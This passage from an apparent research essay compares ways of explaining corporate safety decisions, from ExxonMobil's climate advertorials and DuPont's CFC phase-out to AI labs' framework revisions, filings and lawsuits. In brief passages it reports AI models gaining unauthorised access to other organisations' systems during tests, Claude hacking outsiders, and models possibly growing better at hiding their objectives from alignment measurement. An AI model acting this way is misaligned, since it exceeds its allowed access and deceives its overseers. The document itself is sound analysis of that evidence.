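Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice-president, replied for the company in *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020). He objected that the study covered less than 3% of the available advertorials and that, as Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* reported, Greenpeace had "cherry-picked" the ones it covered. He also objected that the study attributed Mobil's advertisements to Exxon, although the two were separate companies until 1999.

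Supran and Oreskes (2020), in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, answered that at most 4% of the advertorials took any position on climate change, so only a small share was relevant. This is a good answer to the objection about the percentage but not to the one about cherry-picking, because an activist group could still have chosen the worst of the relevant advertorials. They addressed cherry-picking in an addendum to the original study, for which they searched the newspaper's archive by keyword and screened the resulting 1,448 advertisements with the help of eight assistants. In the larger set, 39 advertorials from 1989 to 2004 took a position, and 72% of those expressed doubt. This was lower than the original 81%, but the conclusion held.

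The objection about separate companies was the stronger one. Before the merger, the advertorials came from Mobil and the internal papers mostly from Exxon, so a conflict between them would not show that one company had contradicted itself. The addendum responds first with evidence from after the merger. Between 2000 and 2004, 12 of the 16 ExxonMobil advertorials that took a position still expressed doubt. In 2004 the company's scientists were publishing papers on how carbon dioxide from human activity affects the climate, while its advertorials stressed gaps in knowledge about the human role. The addendum also gives evidence that Mobil had its own access to the science. A 1983 internal report discussed possible warming of 3 to 6 degrees Fahrenheit and warned that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. A decade later, Mobil's foundation was giving Columbia University $25,000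 a year for climate research, partly so that Mobil could take part in the debate over regulation.

Each side also pointed to the other's funding. ExxonMobil had paid for the critical review that Swarup cited, and the Rockefeller Family Fund had helped pay for the original study. Funding is a reason to check the coding, which anyone can do because the researchers published their supporting quotations. ExxonMobil has not disputed how they coded any document.

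Supran and Oreskes call their method content analysis, and it establishes what happened more firmly than why. A wide gap between private and public statements rules out ignorance across the whole company, but it doesn't show who decided to publish the doubts. Executives may have ordered a campaign of deception, or a public affairs department may have worked from its own material and rarely spoken to the scientists. Testing these explanations requires other evidence, such as drafts of the advertorials and the names of the people who approved them. A 1988 Exxon strategy memo that recommended emphasising uncertainty comes closer to showing intent than any of the percentages.

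The study's tiny p-values also need careful interpretation, because the statistical test treats each document as a separate piece of evidence, while advertorials from one campaign are more like repeated statements from a single press office. The gap is wide enough that the finding probably holds anyway, but the same problem might undermine a study of an AI lab with only a dozen blog posts. Such a study should also compare statements by the same company, on the same claim and from the same period, to avoid the objections ExxonMobil raised to this one.

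### DuPont: twenty days in March 1988

DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont disputed the theory, but promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 that it would stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs harmed health by depleting ozone. On 24 March 1988 it announced that it would phase them out. The case is unusual among corporate safety decisions because the company kept a conditional promise. DuPont maintained that it had acted on time, though its critics thought it was thirteen years late.

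There are three competing explanations for DuPont's change of position on CFCs. New science may have changed its executives' minds. They may have expected governments to ban CFCs anyway. Or they may have wanted a ban because substitutes would be more expensive and DuPont was well placed to sell them.

The timing in March 1988 favours the first explanation. On 4 March, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators who had reminded him of the 1975 promise that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March, the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone had already declined over the heavily populated northern hemisphere. A DuPont scientist, Mack McFarland, had taken part in the panel's work and could explain it to the company's managers. On 24 March, DuPont reversed its position. Its ability to make substitutes can't have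 changed much in those twenty days, so commercial advantage alone does not easily explain why Heckert rejected dramatic cuts on 4 March.

Regulation is harder to exclude as an explanation. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required countries to halve their use of CFCs, on 14 March, one day before the panel reported. But the vote was unanimous, and DuPont already supported the treaty. Executives already expected approval on 4 March, so the vote can't easily explain why they had changed their minds by 24 March. The panel's report, though, could have led them to expect stricter regulation by making a complete ban look likely. In that case the science changed their minds partly by making them fear regulation, so evidence for one explanation isn't evidence against the other.

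The company's research spending, which covers a longer period, supports a different explanation. DuPont looked for substitutes in the late 1970s, when the United States banned most CFC spray cans and seemed likely to go further. It wound the programme down around 1981, after Ronald Reagan's election made new rules unlikely, and restarted it in 1986 as international negotiations gathered pace. We would expect this pattern if executives had responded only to the threat of regulation. It fits less well with the explanation that they were responding to the science. Estimates of future ozone loss did fall in the early 1980s, and British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, but in 1986 researchers had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole.

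The budget also helps test the commercial explanation. Some European officials suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes and were using the ozone scare to win the market. A secret lead would have required years of research, but DuPont had largely suspended its search for substitutes for about five years. A weaker version of the explanation remains plausible, because substitutes cost much more than CFCs and nobody would buy them while CFCs remained legal. Once DuPont had restarted its research, it had reason to prefer a rule that bound all of its competitors.

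In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), a study of DuPont's regulatory strategy, James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue that the company came to see international controls as a commercial opportunity. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives more weight to authoritative scientific assessments and how they changed what governments and companies thought possible. The disagreement persists partly because the two sides emphasise different outcomes. Commercial interest does more to explain why DuPont backed an international treaty in 1986 and 1987, while the panel's report does more to explain why it went beyond the treaty in March 1988. A record of how much executives expected to earn from substitutes, and when they formed that expectation, would further separate the explanations.

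For AI companies, budgets may be the most useful part of this case, because researchers and equipment cost more than a press release. If a lab says it delayed a promised safeguard because the technical problem was hard, its records should show people working on the problem throughout the delay. If the team instead shrank whenever a bill stalled in the legislature and grew when the bill revived, expected regulation would explain the lab's behavior better.

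### Archives, inquiries and the passage of time

All of this research depended on records that organisations did not choose to publish. The Challenger commission could make people testify under oath and compel NASA to hand over its files, which included routine records such as rule books and daily activity sheets. Lawsuits revealed Ford's crash tests, and a former executive testified in court. Journalists found many of Exxon's internal papers, and ExxonMobil later published some of them itself to argue that its critics had quoted selectively. State attorneys general subpoenaed more. DuPont's chairman put his position in writing because senators had asked him to.

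The researchers also had the advantage of working long after the events. Vaughan published ten years after the Challenger accident, and Lee and Ermann nearly thirty years after the Pinto went on sale. By then, people had retired and had less to lose by talking, and the companies had less reason to protect old plans. Documents that become available late can matter a great deal. In 2020, Supran and Oreskes used papers missing from their 2017 study to make their case about Mobil's own knowledge.

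Researchers studying AI labs mostly have neither advantage. No public archive holds a lab's safety files as the National Archives hold NASA's, and apart from what court cases bring out, outsiders depend largely on what companies publish and what employees tell reporters. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than a year ago, and most of the people involved still have careers and shares that depend on the industry. Relying on published accounts can mislead researchers, as it did at first in the Challenger case. The amoral-calculator explanation fitted the commission's published report well enough to convince Vaughan, until she read the unpublished rule books.

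## The sources available on AI labs

AI companies wrote most of the public record of their own safety decisions. A stock-market listing, a lawsuit and two sets of rules have since added documents that the companies had to produce or would rather have kept private. How much any of these sources can prove depends on who wrote it, for whom, how long after the decision, and what the writer stood to lose by lying.

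### What companies publish about themselves

Successive versions of a safety framework are the most dependable of these documents, because the text is the commitment. Policy staff write them for regulators, customers and the public, and usually publish them around the day they take effect. Researchers can use them for hoop tests about timing. For example, the claim that a company had formally dropped a commitment by March fails if the April version still contains it.

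Anthropic dates every version of its RSP and by July 2026 had published *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). For some revisions it also publishes a redline, a copy that marks each deletion and insertion. In April 2026 its version page had redlines for 2.2, 3.1 and 3.2 but not for 3.0, the rewrite that removed the pause commitment. The omission may not be significant, since a redline of a complete rewrite would show nearly everything struck out, but researchers have to compare the two texts themselves.

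A changelog can record the reasons for changes as well as their dates. Anthropic said it had clarified two passages of version 3.0 because readers found them unclear. One passage defined a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and it could have meant doubling either the overall rate of progress or researchers' productivity. This reason is unusually easy to test, because if readers prompted the change, some of them should have raised the problem between 24 February and 2 April. Most stated reasons cannot be checked this way, and changelogs omit many changes.

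Old versions can also disappear. While assembling a collection of frameworks, Zhu had to take fourteen files from the Internet Archive and could not find three known versions. In nine cases a company had replaced a file without changing the version label. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier texts of a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so outsiders can read its changelog but can't check it against those texts. Anyone planning a study should save dated copies now, including of pages that companies keep updating, such as Anthropic's account of how it meets its voluntary commitments.

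A system card is the document a company publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. It helps establish what the company knew by the time of release. For example, Anthropic warned in its cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 that it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had crossed the AI-research threshold. The company repeated the warning on 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 took effect. The claim that this difficulty helped cause the rewrite therefore passes a hoop test. The cards don't show whether executives considered the difficulty when they approved the rewrite.

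Version 3.0 introduced two further documents. Risk Reports estimate the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models. GovAI notes that they are due every three to six months, so one may appear long after the decision it describes. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments. An archive of former goals shows when each was removed and what Anthropic said had happened to it. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic recorded that it had launched its planned "moonshot" research projects, and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. But Anthropic judges its own success, and launching a project is easy. The Roadmap would be stronger evidence if it gave budgets and staff numbers, like those that made DuPont's research programme so informative.

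A company's admissions of failure are more believable than its claims of success. In October 2024 Anthropic reported several shortfalls under its first RSP, including a round of evaluations finished three days late. It then lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying it wanted to avoid rushed testing. The report is good evidence that Anthropic missed the deadline, but weaker evidence of why it changed the interval, since a company that just wanted to run fewer evaluations would probably have given the same reason. A company may also admit small failures without disclosing large ones.

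Companies write incident reports quickly and sometimes revise them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. One concerns a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders resulted from a misconfiguration and were not a sign of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled it better. Such a first report is useful mainly as a dated statement to compare with later ones.

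### What the public sees and what regulators see

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) both require companies to explain changes to their frameworks, but to different readers. Unlike the California law, the European code is voluntary, and companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | California | European Union |
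|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | A changed framework and a justification within 30 days; a transparency report with each new model | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to reduce risk |
| What only regulators see | Assessments of risk from the company's internal use of its models; reports of critical safety incidents | The full framework and a changelog, within five business days of an update; full model reports; reports of serious incidents |
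| What companies must keep | Unredacted versions of documents they redacted, for five years | Records of their safety work, for at least ten years |

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* gives a company thirty days to publish any "material modification" to its framework, along with a justification. The company could therefore work under a changed framework for up to a month before the public sees it. The justification alone is weak evidence of motive, since it may be an excuse. It is mainly useful as an early record of the company's explanation, which researchers can compare with any emails that emerge years later.

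The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, according to the law firm ZwillGen. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that fines reach $1 million per violation, but that it is unclear what counts as violating a framework. The fine is trivial for a company worth around a trillion dollars, though a finding that it had misled the public could cost it much more.

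Researchers need to check which document these duties apply to. In December 2025 Anthropic adopted the Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the California law and kept the RSP as a voluntary policy. Changing the RSP therefore may not trigger the thirty-day rule, and breaking it may not violate the statute. Calvin calls the compliance framework weaker and complains that it contains nothing binding about models the company uses internally. Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility.

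Regulators learn things that the public doesn't. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours in some cases. The state exempts these reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the office will publish only anonymised totals. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, so many incidents may never reach the office. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) lists unauthorised access to a model's weights, for example, only where it results in death or bodily injury. The public does get the transparency report, which companies may include in a system card.

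The European rules produce better evidence, but less of it is public. Under the code's *Safety and Security Chapter*, a signatory must tell the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, how and why it has changed its framework. The AI Office can ask follow-up questions, and the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to a formal request. If a company gave the office one reason and the public another, the discrepancy would be close to a smoking gun. But Article 78 of the Act requires officials to keep these submissions confidential. The public gets only high-level summaries, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that even these are required only when they would help to reduce risk. The ten-year retention rule matters more for future research, because a court or public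 inquiry could still find the records in the 2030s.

### Anthropic's statements to investors

A company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it can sell shares to the American public. Lawyers and executives prepare it for investors. The SEC does not vouch for its accuracy, but buyers can sue over a materially false or misleading statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them, and deliberate falsehood is a crime. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, therefore exposes the company to more legal risk than any other document in which it has described its approach to safety.

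That danger encourages companies to warn about everything. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing and 15,600 in Meta's. A warning protects the company if things go wrong, so its lawyers would include it whether or not executives worried about it. Anthropic concedes that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. This shows that the company foresaw a conflict between speed and safety, but not that the conflict decided any particular case.

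Statements about what has already happened carry more weight. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It also admitted that people had circumvented its safeguards, as ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reported. Anthropic worded its claim about the models' motives more carefully, saying it had found no evidence that they pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. That claim is easier to defend in court than the flat statement to Congress, which Anthropic had withdrawn, because it describes what Anthropic found rather than what the models' goals were.

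According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company also warns in the filing that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline as they get better at hiding their objectives. This passage fits the "sincere belief" explanation for the weaker RSP, but it is only a straw in the wind because it appeared eight months after the change and would also fit most of the rival explanations.

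The filing is vaguer on future commitments. After a close reading, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company will accept outside evaluators working inside it but will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In his public reply to Calvin that same month, Amodei listed safety measures that had been "very costly to us commercially". Investors and safety advocates want to hear different things, so neither the filing nor the reply alone is a good guide to what the company would give up.

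The S-1 is most useful on who holds power. It describes a trust that can elect a majority of the directors, and a special share that gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. These facts can rule out explanations that depend on someone having a power they didn't have. But Anthropic planned to issue the founders' share only just before the offering closed, so that share can't explain anything the company did in February.

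Investors have a right to be told about important events, so researchers can also use companies' disclosures to date decisions. Anthropic disclosed its training delay eleven days after its shares began trading. If executives had decided on the delay before the sale and it mattered to investors, the final prospectus should have mentioned it. An omission would suggest that they decided later or thought the delay too minor to disclose.

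### Musk v. OpenAI and testimony to Congress

Labs' private messages become public mainly through court cases. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024, claiming it had abandoned its charitable mission. The case made public founders' emails, depositions and, in 2026, trial testimony. The emails are valuable because people wrote them to colleagues while they were still making decisions. Witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution for perjury, and courts can punish a party that hides or destroys documents.

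One email bears on OpenAI's decision to stop publishing details of its most capable models. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, then its research director, wrote to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. He added that not sharing the science would be fine, although sharing it was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk replied, "Yup." The email shows that OpenAI's leaders had accepted the idea three years before the company took a billion dollars from Microsoft in 2019, the commercial turn to which critics often trace its secrecy. This is strong evidence against the view that the idea came from the Microsoft deal, but it does little to explain why the leaders acted when they did. OpenAI released the email in 2024 to rebut Musk, so researchers also need the messages it had no reason to release.

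Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, gave a recorded deposition that was played at the trial. She testified that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had told her the legal department did not think a new model needed to go before the company's deployment safety board, and that what Altman told her was not true. Murati took part in the conversation, so her testimony is better evidence of what Altman said than of why he said it. He might have wanted to launch sooner, or he might have misunderstood the lawyers. Messages between Altman and the lawyers would help to distinguish between these explanations.

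Sworn testimony can still be second-hand. Before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo criticising him. Sutskever acknowledged in his deposition that much of his material had come from Murati, so the memo and Murati's testimony are not independent evidence. The lawyers also chose their questions to win a case about OpenAI's charitable mission, and safety decisions came up only where they helped one side.

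Congressional testimony appears sooner but is usually less detailed. Knowingly lying to Congress is a crime, but prosecutors rarely bring such cases, and members seldom have internal documents they can use to challenge a witness. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it. If that is right, the explanation that safety testing delayed the release passes a hoop test, but the company could have been fixing other problems during the same months. In September 2024 William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told senators that for long periods while he worked there, hundreds of the company's engineers could have bypassed its controls and stolen its most advanced systems. His testimony is useful evidence about whether OpenAI's security matched its promises.

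### Former staff, leaks and outside monitors

Former employees can describe arguments that were never written down. Reporters publish their accounts within days or months, often without naming them. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, draws on three former employees and two people familiar with the company to describe its struggle to keep a safety-conscious culture as it grew past 5,000 staff. Several former employees told Nolan that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they distrusted its leaders on safety, and some said that personal conflict between Altman and Amodei played a part. These accounts are hard to weigh because readers can't tell how many of these people were present in 2020 rather than repeating a story that everyone at the company knows.

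Employees who resign in protest often have strong views about the lab, and those who stay often own shares in it, so both groups' accounts can be biased. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns, gave up a well-paid job, which makes it more likely that he meant what he said but doesn't make his account of meetings he did not attend more reliable.

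Legal agreements keep other people silent. In 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose their shares unless they promised not to criticise it, and the company then dropped the practice. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post hostile to Anthropic on an effective altruism forum, cites former employees who say that Anthropic's agreements also contained explicit gag clauses. Latham & Watkins' *California assumes role as lead US regulator of AI* explains that California's law now protects certain employees from retaliation if they report serious dangers or violations to the state's attorney general or to federal regulators. The law doesn't extend that protection to conversations with academics. A lack of complaints from former staff is therefore poor evidence that they had none.

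Leaks can supply documents that no company would choose to publish. In October 2026 a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress became public. Mowshowitz describes it as stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and notes that it would have overridden many state laws. Researchers normally have to ask whether a leaked document is genuine and what the leaker held back. In this case, Amodei showed that the draft was genuine by discussing it in public. The draft is good evidence of the rules Anthropic wanted, so it is relevant to any explanation that involves anticipated regulation. Using it to explain decisions made months earlier would require other evidence.

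Staff also explain decisions on public forums, as Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky did when the company changed its Responsible Scaling Policy. These posts are often franker and more detailed than official announcements, and other specialists question them in the comments. But employees face no specific penalty for deceiving themselves, and those who defend a decision have usually helped to make it.

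Independent monitors can date policy changes, but they can't see the motives behind them. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs a Watchtower that logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. These logs can show that a company changed a text before the event that supposedly caused the change. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks and concluded that many commitments are too vague for outsiders to determine whether a company has kept them. They also gave seven of the companies zero for involving internal auditors. At a company without such audits, some records useful to a future inquiry may never have existed.

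### Interviewing the people who decided

An interviewer can ask about the exact step that the documents leave out. Fairfield's study of Chile and Vaughan's study of Challenger both relied partly on interviews. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable set of interviews about a lab's safety decision.

A random sample of employees would be of little use, because only a few people take part in any one decision. *Process Tracing and Elite Interviewing* (Oisín Tansey, 2007) recommends picking the people most involved and asking each of them who else to interview. At an AI company, these referrals will predictably be one-sided, because the press office will suggest people who support the decision, and someone who resigned over it will suggest others who did the same. A researcher should start with both and record who refused to talk.

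Interview questions about events produce better evidence than questions about motives. An executive who is asked why the company dropped a commitment will probably repeat the announcement. It is more useful to ask when the executive first saw a draft without the commitment, who had written it, and what objections people raised. If two participants independently say that the first draft predated a competitor's release, that would seriously weaken the explanation that the release prompted the change. Calendar entries or messages would help to confirm the date.

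Interviewees face no legal penalty for misleading a researcher, and their memories drift towards the official version of events. Many will talk only if the researcher withholds their names, which prevents readers from judging their reliability. The researcher can at least state whether each person attended the relevant meeting and whether they still held shares in the lab. People speak more candidly as time passes, but they also remember less accurately. A reasonable compromise is to interview them soon after the event, seal the transcripts, and agree a date for releasing them.

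### What each source can prove

The table ranks the sources from strongest to weakest by how much they can usually prove about why a lab acted. A single document can be much stronger or weaker evidence than is typical of its type.

| Source | Penalty for falsehood | Usual delay | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal messages and drafts from court cases | Court sanctions for hiding or forging them | Years | Smoking-gun tests of motive; hoop tests of timing |
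| Sworn testimony | Prosecution for perjury | Months to years | Smoking-gun tests, if the witness was present |
| Confidential reports to regulators | Fines | Days to weeks, but not public | Possibly smoking-gun tests, if a court or inquiry obtains them |
| Research interviews | None in law | Months to years | Smoking-gun tests if first-hand and corroborated; otherwise straws in the wind |
| Leaks and reporting from inside companies | Libel suits; loss of reputation | Days to months | Occasionally a smoking-gun test, if a genuine document emerges; otherwise leads to follow |
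| Registration statement | Investor lawsuits; prosecution | Months | Hoop tests of who held power and what had happened; straws in the wind on motive |
| Framework versions, redlines and monitors' logs | Mostly reputation | Same day to a month | Hoop tests of what changed and when |
| System cards, Risk Reports and incident reports | Fines in California for material falsehoods | Same day to six months | Hoop tests of what the company knew |
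| Published justifications, staff posts and Roadmap goals | Mostly reputation; fines in some cases | Same day to a month | Straws in the wind; a dated story to check against later evidence |

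## Biases in what companies publish

Researchers studying a change to a safety framework usually start with the company's own account of it, such as a changelog or a blog post. Zhu's September 2026 study is the first systematic measurement of how much these accounts leave out.

### How much changes without notice

Zhu collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had revised theirs, and Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions. For each pair, Zhu matched every commitment in the older version to its counterpart in the newer one, then looked for additions. This produced 710 entries. A change counts as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. For example, replacing "we will" with "we may" is material, but rewording a commitment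 at the same strength is not.

Zhu classified each material change by what someone who read only the company's account would learn. A change was announced if that reader would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partially announced if the account mentioned the commitment or its general class but not what had happened to it. Otherwise, it was silent. Partially announced changes count as silent under the strict reading but not under the lenient one.

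Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account. The other four were xAI's, which published none. The eight contained 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one:

| Revision | Material changes | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) | Weakenings silent (strict) | Strengthenings silent (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 21 of 47 | 6 of 10 |
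| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 43 of 56 | 3 of 4 |
| OpenAI, first version to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 19 of 30 | 1 of 2 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 17 of 17 | 4 of 7 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 10 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 6 of 11 | 6 of 13 |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 10 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
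| **All eight** | **392** | **64%** | **30%** | **130 of 187** | **28 of 54** |

Some of the omissions are important. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress speeding up substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The new version dropped the figure and the dates, but the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its definitions. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced a general promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Later versions still promised to pause training in some circumstances, but Zhu found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account. A history of the pause commitment that relied on Anthropic's announcements could therefore miss this step, which came sixteen months before the company removed the commitment.

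Companies sometimes say plainly that they have weakened a safety commitment. Meta wrote in its changelog that it had changed the consequence of reaching its "high" risk threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

The 64% figure also depends on how one counts. The strict rate falls to 49% if announcing any change in a section of a framework counts as announcing every change in it. The 392 changes exclude five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a redline, which shows every change. Nobody has made the same measurement for other regulated industries, so it is hard to say whether 64% is unusually high.

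### Decoupling and structural secrecy

Across all twelve pairs, companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Where a company gave an account of its changes, the account left out 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings on the strict reading. Zhu sees such a gap as a sign of decoupling.

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt the formal structures outsiders expect, then keep their daily work separate because following those structures closely would interfere with it. Nils Brunsson later described how organisations facing conflicting demands satisfy some with talk and others with action, which he called organised hypocrisy. A company that behaves this way would describe the safeguards it adds and say less about the ones it loosens.

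Structural secrecy, the other explanation that Zhu tests, would leave gaps that do not tend to favour the company. The people who write a changelog know which changes they meant to make, but may not notice others. This explanation fits the finding that companies only partially announced a third of all changes, because staff who think of a revision as a set of themes will describe those themes and overlook individual commitments.

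The evidence for decoupling is weaker than the pooled figures suggest. On the lenient reading, companies failed to mention nearly equal shares of weakenings (33%) and strengthenings (30%), but they described the weakenings more vaguely. Much of the difference on the strict reading also comes from Google DeepMind, which identified none of its 23 weakenings in its accounts. Without its two revisions, the strict rates are 65% for weakenings and 59% for strengthenings. The difference is reversed in Anthropic's first revision and almost absent in its version 3.0, where the rates are 77% and 75%. The pooled result is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic in particular hides its weakenings.

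The coding adds further doubt, because a Claude model did the first pass and only Zhu and Claude models checked it. Two other Claude models re-coded a sample of fifty changes as announced, partially announced or silent. Their agreement with Zhu was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partially announced, the distinction that produces the difference between weakenings and strengthenings. The overall strict rate held up better when Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, moving only from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%.

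Even a large and reliable difference would not show that anyone intended to mislead, because changelog writers who were just proud of the new parts would produce it too. Evidence of intent would have to come from inside the company. A draft changelog that listed a weakening, and a message asking for that entry to be removed, would be close to smoking-gun evidence.

### Reasons a company would give anyway

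Suppose a company postpones a model and says it did so for safety. If that was the real reason, the probability that the company would say so is perhaps 0.95. If the real reason was a shortage of chips, the probability might still be 0.90, because safety sounds better. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so a researcher who started at 50% confidence that safety was the reason should move to about 51%.

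With the same numbers, a company's not mentioning safety would be more informative. The probability of this omission is 0.05 if safety was the reason and 0.10 if it wasn't, so it would halve the odds that safety was the reason. Researchers should therefore take note when a company passes up an easy chance to claim credit.

Companies would make many of their public statements whether or not they were true. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", as City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported. A company with mediocre safeguards would say this too.

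Employees can also have self-serving reasons for what they say. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports that three dismissed workers say OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information. Each side would probably say this whatever had happened, and both accounts could be partly true, since someone might mishandle information while raising a concern. Personnel records would be more useful than either statement. If they showed that OpenAI had only warned other employees who mishandled similar information but had not criticised the company, that would strongly support the workers' account.

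A company's stated reason for a decision is more informative when it includes details that someone could check. "We delayed the model because it failed a particular test on 2 March" is riskier to invent than "we take safety seriously", because a former employee or a court document could contradict it.

### Hindsight and legal drafting

People who explain past decisions know how they turned out and tend to make separate choices look like one plan. In his reply to Calvin in October 2026, Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. He presented the company's record as the result of a strategy it had held "for many years". Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions were costly but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

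Hindsight can also distort estimates of how much a company sacrificed. Amodei said that Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, he estimated that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October he could see how quickly competitors had advanced, which executives could only guess in February. Their guess is what matters for explaining the decision, so a forecast from February would be much better evidence of what they were willing to give up.

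Lawyers introduce a different bias because they write for the people who might sue. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. The filing exists to inform investors, so this is a fair criticism of the disclosure rules but weak evidence that executives ignored those risks. Mowshowitz observes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. This wording leaves out who is creating the danger, which could reflect legal caution as easily as indifference.

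The filing's length isn't a reliable sign of candour either. Its risk factors run to more than four times as many words as Meta's did, but the chart Mills published also gives 50,400 words for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company. Much of the difference from Meta may therefore be due to how lawyers now write these documents.

Legal caution began well before the filing became public. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft of the filing. It issued the notice under a securities rule that limits what such announcements may contain. From then until trading began on 19 November, anything the company said about safety could also have affected the share sale. If its explanation of an earlier decision changed during that period, a researcher should ask whether the company had learned something new or its lawyers had changed the wording.

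### Contracts that keep staff quiet

A non-disparagement agreement forbids someone from criticising a company, even if the criticism is true and relies only on public information. A confidentiality agreement forbids someone from revealing private information, whether or not it is flattering. Both reduce the available evidence, but non-disparagement agreements directly remove unfavourable evidence. Confidentiality agreements can have a similar effect in practice, because the company can still release the private information that suits it.

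OpenAI dropped non-disparagement restrictions in 2024. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, describes growing frustration at Google DeepMind in London over legally binding limits on what staff may say. This dispute, which The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* also covers, is about confidentiality rather than disparagement.

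These agreements also affect who speaks. A researcher who finds five critical former employees and no satisfied ones can't conclude that most former employees are critical, because satisfied people have less reason to risk breaking an agreement. It helps to ask every interviewee what they signed, and to ask the company to waive it for the study.

### Ninety-two days in Australia

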